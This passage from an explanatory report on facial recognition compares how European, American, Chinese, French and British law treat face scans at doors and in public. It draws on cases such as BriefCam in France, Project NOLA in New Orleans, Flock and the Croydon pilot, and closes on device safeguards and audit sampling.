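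The Guardia Civil did not have to rely on consent, because Spanish law gives police forces the task of guarding their buildings. The AEPD accepted that cards, PINs and staff checks would protect the site less well, since people can lose, lend or tamper with them.

The design helped the Guardia Civil's case, but so did having a stronger reason than Aena and a statute behind it. The AEPD was also fairly generous about the evidence. It said the application could have explained more precisely what was wrong with the old system, and the published reply gives no figures for lost or borrowed cards. It also suggested that some people or less sensitive areas might not need biometric checks, which is particularly relevant to residents who are just going home.

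### How good are the operators' reasons?

Operators usually want face recognition because cards get lost or lent, queues are slow, shared readers are unhygienic and security is too weak. How much the technology helps depends on its design, and the design that regulators prefer is somewhat less convenient.

| Problem | Central gallery, nothing to carry | Template on the person's card or phone |
|---|---|---|
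| Lost cards | No cards to lose | People still lose them, but a finder cannot get in |
| Lent cards | Prevents the borrower from getting in | Prevents the borrower from getting in |
| Slow entry | Faster than taking out a card | Usually no faster than a card alone |
| Hygiene | Nothing to touch | Nothing to touch with a contactless reader |

Card lending is the best reason to use face recognition at the door, because neither a plain card nor a PIN prevents it. A PIN does stop a stranger who finds a card, so an operator whose only problem is lost cards has a simpler solution. An operator that cites lending should be able to say how often it happens. Serco could not, although it could have found out with a few weeks of spot checks at the door.

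Face scans usually save little time. If a scan is two seconds quicker than a card, an employee who enters twice a day, 220 days a year, saves about 15 minutes over the year. The saving matters more when thousands of people arrive at once, as at a stadium, but failed scans and separate queues for people who refuse will offset part of it.

Hygiene is a reason to replace a fingerprint reader or a keypad, but not a contactless card, which only its holder needs to touch.

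Security can justify extensive biometric checks at a server room or a police building, but only after preparation such as an impact assessment. Spain's football league, LaLiga, introduced biometric access to fan stands in the 2015/16 season as part of a campaign against violence and racism. According to Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics*, the AEPD later fined the league €1 million for failing to carry out an impact assessment, and LaLiga disputes the fine.

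### People who never enrolled

A camera at a door can also scan people who are only passing by. Suppose a laboratory has 50 enrolled staff and opens onto a corridor that 500 people, including the staff, use every day. A device that tries to match every face in view will compute templates for 450 people who never agreed to it, even if it deletes each template within a second.

The EDPB says an operator relying on consent also needs it from passengers who have not enrolled, and should otherwise avoid scanning them. It suggests separate, clearly marked lanes, and a camera whose depth of field and capture area exclude people in the background. Where enrolled and other passengers use the same device, the camera should start only when a consenting passenger activates it. The EDPB does not want the equipment to capture images of anyone else, even if it never records or analyses the images.

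A card or phone makes it much easier to avoid scanning people who have not enrolled, because the camera can stay off until somebody presents one and the software can then compare only the nearest face. The main convenience of a gallery system is that it recognises staff as they approach, but without a card or phone to trigger the camera, it also scans bystanders. At a ground like Osasuna's, where three in four season-ticket holders did not use face recognition, a shared gate without separation could scan far more unenrolled people than enrolled ones.

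### Consent in Illinois

The US state of Illinois relies much more heavily on consent. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release before it scans the geometry of their faces. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. The Act does not require the company to show that an access card would be inadequate.

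Under the Illinois law, an employer may make the release a condition of employment, so Serco's staff would have had a weaker objection there if Serco had given them the right form and they had signed it. The law does not cover state or local government bodies, including public schools.

The Act is nevertheless powerful because people can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

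In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that every unlawful scan gives rise to a new claim. An employer whose 2,000 staff each scan their faces twice a day, 220 days a year, would collect 880,000 scans a year and face a theoretical $880 million in damages. The state amended the law in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. This reduces the employer's theoretical damages to $2 million, which is still enough to justify collecting signed consent.

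Design also matters in Illinois, where an appeals court dismissed claims over Face ID and Touch ID in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) because the data stay on the user's own device, so Apple neither possesses nor collects them. A company that searches every face cannot obtain a written release from people who are only walking past.

### Alternatives in China

China has a rule aimed directly at entrances where facial recognition is the only way in. It is part of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025. Compulsory face scans at hotel check-ins and the entrances to residential areas had caused wide concern, according to The Star's *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025).

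Under Article 10, an operator may not make face recognition the only means of verifying identity if another method can achieve the same purpose. The operator must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to people who refuse. A housing estate that has always managed with key fobs would find it hard to justify a gate that opens only by face recognition. However, other national rules can override this article, and an operator can argue, much as it could in Europe, that no other method achieves the same purpose.

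Where consent is the legal basis, the Measures also require it to be voluntary and separate from other agreements. They forbid operators to coerce people into face checks in the name of better service. In public places, the equipment must be necessary for public security, with a defined capture area and clear signs. These rules give bystanders notice but, unlike the EDPB's approach, do not aim to avoid capturing them.

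Face data must normally stay on the recognition device, and the operator may not send them over the internet unless the person separately agrees or a law allows it. This rule favours edge equipment more directly than European law does. A door device that holds the templates of 2,000 residents could comply with the storage rule, although the EDPB rejected this kind of operator-controlled gallery for airports. An operator that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

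The Measures encourage operators to use the national population database and the state's online identity service, so that fewer companies collect face data. This reduces the risk to residents from a landlord's poorly secured server but makes them depend more on the state. The airport design that the EDPB prefers instead leaves the face template with the passenger.

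## How the same cameras can become tools of surveillance

A face reader that opens a staff door and a camera that looks for wanted people in a crowd can run the same software. They differ in whose face templates are in the gallery, which faces the software examines, how long it keeps the results and who receives them. An administrator can change all of this without touching the camera. Halfway through its trial at Willesden Green, Transport for London made a change of this kind when it stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders.

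### From a staff door to a watchlist

Suppose a station has face readers at its staff doors and cameras in its halls that report abandoned luggage, all connected to one edge server. Five settings separate this system from a surveillance system:

| Setting | Doors and luggage | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 2,000 staff who enrolled | 10,000 people whom the police want to find |
| Faces examined | The nearest one, after somebody presents a card | Every face in view |
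| Unmatched faces | Deleted within a second | Kept for 30 days |
| Rule | Report a bag that stands alone for two minutes | Report a particular person wherever he or she appears |
| Recipients | The station's control room | Police and other agencies |

The new gallery takes up only 20 megabytes, so storage is no obstacle. The retention period probably matters most. If the server deletes unmatched faces at once, it can find only people who are already on the watchlist. If it keeps them for a month, police can add a name today and see where that person was recorded over the past 30 days.

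A longer list also produces more false alerts. If 100,000 people pass the cameras and the software compares each of them with 10,000 templates, it makes a billion comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, that gives

$$100{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 1{,}000$$

false matches. If 20 people on the list also pass and the software recognises 18 of them, fewer than 2% of the alerts are correct. With a single missing person in the gallery, the same crowd would produce a false match only about once in ten days.

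The hardware sets some limits. Cameras mounted high up take poor pictures of faces, and an old edge device may lack the processing power for face recognition. But searches by clothing can work without a clear picture of the face.

### Face recognition that arrived with an update

BriefCam, an Israeli program owned by Canon, makes recordings faster to search. It combines people and vehicles that passed at different times into one short clip, and filters them by features such as clothing, size and direction. French police began using it in 2015, and the gendarmerie, which mainly polices rural areas, in 2017. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police were secretly using its face recognition function. The interior ministry then ordered an inspection.

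*Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024) found that police had not bought their video analysis software for face recognition, because it lacked that function at the time of the first purchases. The publisher added the function in a November 2018 update without drawing particular attention to it. It was on by default, and an administrator had to take technical steps to turn it off. Users could load up to 500 photographs and search for those faces in their recordings. By the time of the inspection, 29 licences (43% of the total) included the function, though some ran on computers without the necessary graphics card.

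The inspectors counted 563 uses of BriefCam, one of which involved face recognition. In that case, after the riots of summer 2023, investigators loaded photographs of suspects, some from the police database of criminal records. The software recognised some of them in street footage, but further investigation ruled out their involvement and police did not arrest them. The search was illegal. It also shows that a correct match may prove little, since the people had been in the street but had not taken part in the damage.

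The count of one is weaker evidence than it seems. The software kept its log for only 365 days, and according to Duthe and colleagues the log did not record which functions a user had activated. The inspectors therefore had to rely on what the police units told them. They were convinced that the units answered in good faith, but many of the figures came from memory, and the gendarmerie's 386 uses covered only 2022 and 2023. Rare use is plausible, because the recordings were often poor and armed robbers tend to cover their faces, but nobody can verify that use was rare.

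Investigators thought of BriefCam as a "super video recorder", and the ministry took eight years to classify it as software that needs a magistrate's authorisation in each case. During those years, no case file mentioned that police had used it.

The inspection also describes a strong example of legitimate use. A man on a scooter had committed a violent assault. The footage was too poor to identify his face, but he wore a distinctive two-coloured T-shirt. Investigators seized hundreds of hours of the town's video over the following days and used software to search it for similar clothing. Nearly ten days after the assault, they found a man in the same T-shirt, which led to his arrest. This search targeted one suspect in a judicial investigation, but the same function could be used to follow anyone in a distinctive T-shirt.

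### What the towns did with it

More than a hundred French towns reportedly had BriefCam software, according to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes on the Normandy coast, bought the software in 2016 and received face recognition through later updates. In November 2023, a court in Caen ordered the group to delete its BriefCam data. The group then commissioned an audit to look for technical evidence that it had used face recognition.

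CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique* found the function switched off and no faces in the folder for search images. According to the log, an IT department account created one face watchlist on 28 February 2023 and deleted it eight seconds later, which looks more like a test or a mistake than a search. However, the log went back only to December 2022. CNPP dates the function to April 2018, seven months earlier than the inspectors do, so the log was missing more than four and a half years of possible use.

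The audit also found that log entries could be altered. The administration screen offered no way to edit them, but two database accounts had the access to do so, and their passwords appeared in the server's event records. CNPP reports no sign of tampering, but someone with access to the server could have removed an entry, so the log could not prove that nothing else had happened.

Residents of Moirans, a small town near Grenoble, had objections to video analytics that applied with or without face recognition. The town used BriefCam software on recordings from 38 cameras, mainly to investigate illegal dumping and damage to street furniture and to find number plates. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) ruled this unlawful because the town had not set an explicit purpose or any safeguards on the type of data, the area, the duration or public information. The prefect's permit for the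 cameras did not cover algorithmic analysis. The court noted that the software could follow a person across several cameras by appearance. The town had to stop using it immediately, according to *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*, a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that brought the case.

CNIL inspected eight communes and found no use of face recognition. CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) explains that some used the software to produce statistics, which is lawful if the public is properly informed. Others searched recordings at the request of judicial investigators, which is also lawful under certain conditions. Some automatically detected illegal parking or gatherings, which was generally prohibited. Six of the eight received formal notices. CNIL also ordered the interior ministry to remove or restrict face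 recognition in its copies of the software. Canon had already withdrawn the function from new sales in France in January 2024.

### Live alerts from private cameras in New Orleans

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited police use of face recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) describes a system that lawmakers had not anticipated. Residents and businesses had installed 200 cameras with face recognition on private property. The cameras sent video to an outside non-profit, Project NOLA, and from 2023 officers received live alerts when the system recognised someone on a wanted list.

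The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. Police also used the network after the 2025 New Year's attack, which killed 14 people, and after ten prisoners escaped from the city jail that May. These are serious purposes, and a live alert can help officers far more than a search a week later. But the number of arrests does not measure how many people the software wrongly flagged, and police used the network to investigate the attack rather than prevent it.

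The ordinance was written on the assumption that police would run the searches. In this case a private group ran the search and sent police the result, so the examiners the city had made responsible for checking matches were not involved. The Washington Post, which exposed the arrangement, reported that the police chief had paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 to check whether they complied with the ordinance. A better rule would cover any match that police receive or act on, whoever owns the camera.

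### Flock and searches across city boundaries

The American company Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. Police forces can search one another's records through its shared platform, so the most important setting is the one that controls who has access. In February 2026, police in Mountain View, California, switched off the city's Flock cameras. The cameras had worked as intended, but police had discovered that a sharing setting let outside agencies, including federal ones, search the data without the city's permission.

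A search for a missing person can also be hard to tell from surveillance. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The search included cameras in some states where abortion is legal. Logging the reason for such a search is useful, but someone in the places that supply the data has to read the log entry and be able to refuse the search.

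In the same month as the Mountain View decision, the doorbell company Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock, shortly after a public backlash over a television advertisement in which neighbourhood cameras searched for a lost dog. Many viewers evidently understood that such a network could also be used to find people.

### Fixed cameras in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police piloted live face recognition with fixed street cameras in Croydon, south London. According to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), the force installed 15 cameras, split between the two ends of a shopping street. Earlier operations had needed a van to carry the cameras and computers. The fixed cameras sent their images to staff elsewhere, which freed the vans for other areas.

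Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives these results for October 2025 to March 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Operations | 24 |
| People who passed the cameras | over 470,000 |
| Arrests | 173 |
| Arrests for breaching court-imposed conditions | 37 |
| False alerts | 1 |

The person the software wrongly flagged spoke briefly with officers and then left. One false alert among 470,000 people is an excellent result, and the true rate is unlikely to be higher than about one in 100,000 (at 95% confidence). At the observed rate, the crowd of 100,000 in the earlier example would produce about 0.2 false alerts instead of 1,000. The objection that live face recognition inevitably overwhelms police with false alerts is therefore wrong for a system like this one.

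The results do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Measuring this would take a test with volunteers, like the one in Essex, where the software missed about half of those on its watchlist.

The Metropolitan Police also report that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. This fall is much harder to attribute to the cameras. The force gives no figure for a similar area without them, and at one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests imply that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, or just over 2% of the time. Arresting repeat offenders and putting extra officers on the street can both reduce crime after the cameras are off, but separating these effects from a general decline would require a comparison with other town centres.

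The safeguards are fairly strong on paper. Officers must be present whenever the cameras are on. Staff draw up a new watchlist for each operation no more than 24 hours in advance and delete it immediately afterwards. But the cameras stay on the lampposts between operations. Running them all day with a permanent watchlist would require a decision and a change of settings, not new equipment.

### What the arrests justify

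Supporters can point to the Croydon arrests of people who would probably have remained free without the cameras, including a man wanted for rape and a woman unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Searches by appearance have also found vulnerable missing people, as in Anyang. An officer who stops one person after an alert may also disturb fewer people than one who stops several because they roughly fit a description.

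Opponents object that police have to scan everyone to find the few they are looking for. In Croydon, about 2,700 people passed the cameras for every arrest. Most of them lost very little privacy if the software deleted their facial embeddings at once, but much more if it kept them. Critics quoted by Inside Croydon call the technology "stop and search on steroids". That comparison fits the number of people checked better than the number stopped.

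The objection is stronger at protests. An Assemblée nationale amendment to France's 2026 security bill was intended to keep algorithmic surveillance away from political and trade union gatherings, on the grounds that surveillance tools were spreading continuously and affecting fundamental freedoms. People may stay at home if they expect police to record who attended, even if they have done nothing illegal. This effect is difficult to measure because police figures don't count the people who stay away. In July 2026, police in Delhi used face recognition at a protest site, after a court had encouraged them to use it to find missing children.

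There is a good case for live searches when the list is short, the people on it are wanted for serious reasons and the system deletes its data on everyone else. The case is much weaker when police add minor offenders or keep a record of everyone who passed. Arrest figures alone cannot be used to tell these two designs apart, because a larger list will usually produce more arrests.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

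The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a face search in the street very differently from a luggage alert. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. The term covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A short delay does not take a system outside the ban. The Act allows three exceptions:

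- a targeted search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- a search for a suspect in one of the serious offences that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, so a live face search for a lost child can be lawful in one member state and illegal in a neighbouring one. A judge or an independent authority must also authorise each search, with limits on its time, place and targets. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

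The definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police, so an arrangement like the one in New Orleans would probably fall under the ban, at least if police had asked for the alerts. A shop that searches for customers it has barred, for its own purposes, would fall outside the ban but would still have to comply with the GDPR, which makes such searches difficult to justify.

Verification at a door is outside the ban because the user takes part and the software only confirms a claimed identity. The Act also excludes such verification from its list of high-risk biometric systems. The ban does not apply to software that reports an abandoned bag or a crowd either, because it identifies nobody. Other parts of the Act may still apply if, for example, the software is a safety component of critical infrastructure. If a police operator switched on face matching in the same cameras,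 a lightly regulated system could become a prohibited one.

The Act classes searches of old recordings as high-risk. Police searching for a suspect must obtain authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, except when first identifying a suspect from objective facts. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence or a missing person. These high-risk obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would leave the ban on live searches in force but postpone the safeguards for recordings, the kind of footage on which French police used BriefCam.

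### What France's RIPOST law changed

France first allowed real-time event detection as an experiment for the 2024 Olympics. Parliament tried to extend it in a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the experiment to 2027. In July 2026 parliament adopted RIPOST, a wide-ranging public order law whose Article 50 extends the experiment again, to 31 December 2030.

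The text published by the Assemblée nationale keeps the stated purpose of preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, but it widens the places where police and other services may use the software:

| Place | Maximum length of each authorisation |
|---|---|
| Events and their surroundings, and public transport | One month, renewable |
| Listed public places with a permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras |
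| Listed public places with an exceptional risk | Three months, renewable |
| Cameras on drones and other aircraft | As long as the permit for the aircraft's cameras |

The interior minister draws up the list of public places. The camera permit in Moirans ran for five years, so a new permit of the same length could cover a permanent site until the experiment ends, without renewal. An authorisation must be suspended if its conditions no longer apply, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

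The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 but struck out several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reports that one of these concerned pseudonyms for police officers. The extension of video analysis appears to have survived. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a summary published after the ruling by a group that campaigned against the measure, lists Article 50 among the provisions adopted. It gives the new limit as three months, renewable, which in parliament's text applies only to exceptional risks. For permanent sites, the promulgated wording matters more than the summary or parliament's text.

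Article 50 leaves in place the 2023 law's ban on biometric data and face recognition in these systems, so the new law expands event detection but not live face searches. It also contains no exception for protests. Besides sporting, recreational and cultural events, Parliament's text now covers "events" put at risk by the size of their attendance, which could include a large demonstration. A joint committee of both houses dropped a separate proposal to legalise software that looks for shoplifters, according to La Quadrature du Net.

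The same law goes further with vehicles. Articles 44 and 45 extend the storage of number plate records to one year and let police make agreements to use data from cameras that towns and private companies operate. Designated officers may search the most recent month of records without a magistrate's authorisation. In a three-year experiment, intelligence units may also use software to look for vehicle movements that suggest organised crime or vehicle theft. The software may not analyse photographs of the occupants, and its alerts cannot be the sole basis for a decision about anyone. However, the decree that sets its search criteria will not be published, so drivers will be unable to find out which journeys the software flags as suspicious.

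Number plate cameras show how access control can become surveillance. A camera that checks whether a car may enter a car park needs the number plate for only a few seconds. Once police can obtain a year of these records from many operators, they can see where the driver has been.

### Police policy in Britain, local laws in America

Britain has no statute specifically on live face recognition. Police rely on their common-law powers, limited by data protection, human rights and equality law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Forces have since published more detailed policies. The 24-hour limit on watchlists in Croydon comes from such a policy rather than an act of Parliament.

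In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. The consultation covers how serious an offence should be to justify a search and who should oversee the police. A statute would be an improvement even if it allowed everything the Metropolitan Police do now, because a force could not relax the rules by rewriting its own policy.

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition, so the rules vary by city and state. In 2019, San Francisco barred its city departments from using it. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, which closes the kind of gap that appeared in New Orleans. Washington State generally requires a warrant for real-time identification or continuous tracking, with exceptions for emergencies and for finding missing people. Even where local rules are strict, a shared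 platform can send data outside the city, as happened in Mountain View.

### Safeguards that equipment can enforce

An edge design can prevent some changes in how cameras are used. The most reliable method is to leave the face recognition program off the device, since a function that is not installed cannot be on by default. The BriefCam case shows that updates must leave it out too. The device can refuse any software that is not digitally signed by both the manufacturer and an independent body that has checked what the update adds.

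| Safeguard | What the device can enforce | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| No face search | Run only approved software without that function | Who approves updates |
| Short watchlist | Reject a gallery above a fixed size | Who deserves to be on it |
| Short retention | Delete embeddings after a set time | Copies that someone has already exported |
| Use only during operations | Cut the camera's power with a physical switch | When to turn it on |
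| Limited sharing | Send data only to approved recipients | What the recipients do with the data |
| Lawful purpose | Demand a case number before a search | Whether the case is genuine |

The device can enforce limits on quantity and time, but it cannot check an officer's reasons for a search. If an officer enters a real case number and searches for a former partner, the software will accept the request. Limiting a system for lost children to 50 entries keeps it from becoming a watchlist of 10,000, but does not stop someone from using one of those entries for a journalist. If the police force holds all the keys needed to change these limits, it can remove them whenever its policy changes, so a court or regulator should hold at least one key.

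Edge processing adds little protection if one central account can override every site, as the Verkada breach showed. Requiring a second approval for changes to galleries, retention periods and recipients would reduce that risk, and routine security updates could still go through quickly.

Checking reasons takes audits, like those on which Fujii's independent recorder depends. If a share *q* of searches is improper and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of including at least one improper search is

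$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1% of searches are improper, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every improper search in the sample. If they miss half of them because the stated reason is false but plausible, the chances of detecting at least one fall to 39% and 78%.

Random checks can detect habits but often miss a single incident. If inspectors had picked 50 of BriefCam's 563 recorded uses at random, they would have had a 9% chance of including the one that involved face recognition. Logs should therefore mark rare, intrusive functions so that inspectors can examine every use of them and sample only the routine searches. The log must also be kept outside the operator's control and for longer than the interval between audits, neither of which was true of BriefCam's log in Normandy.
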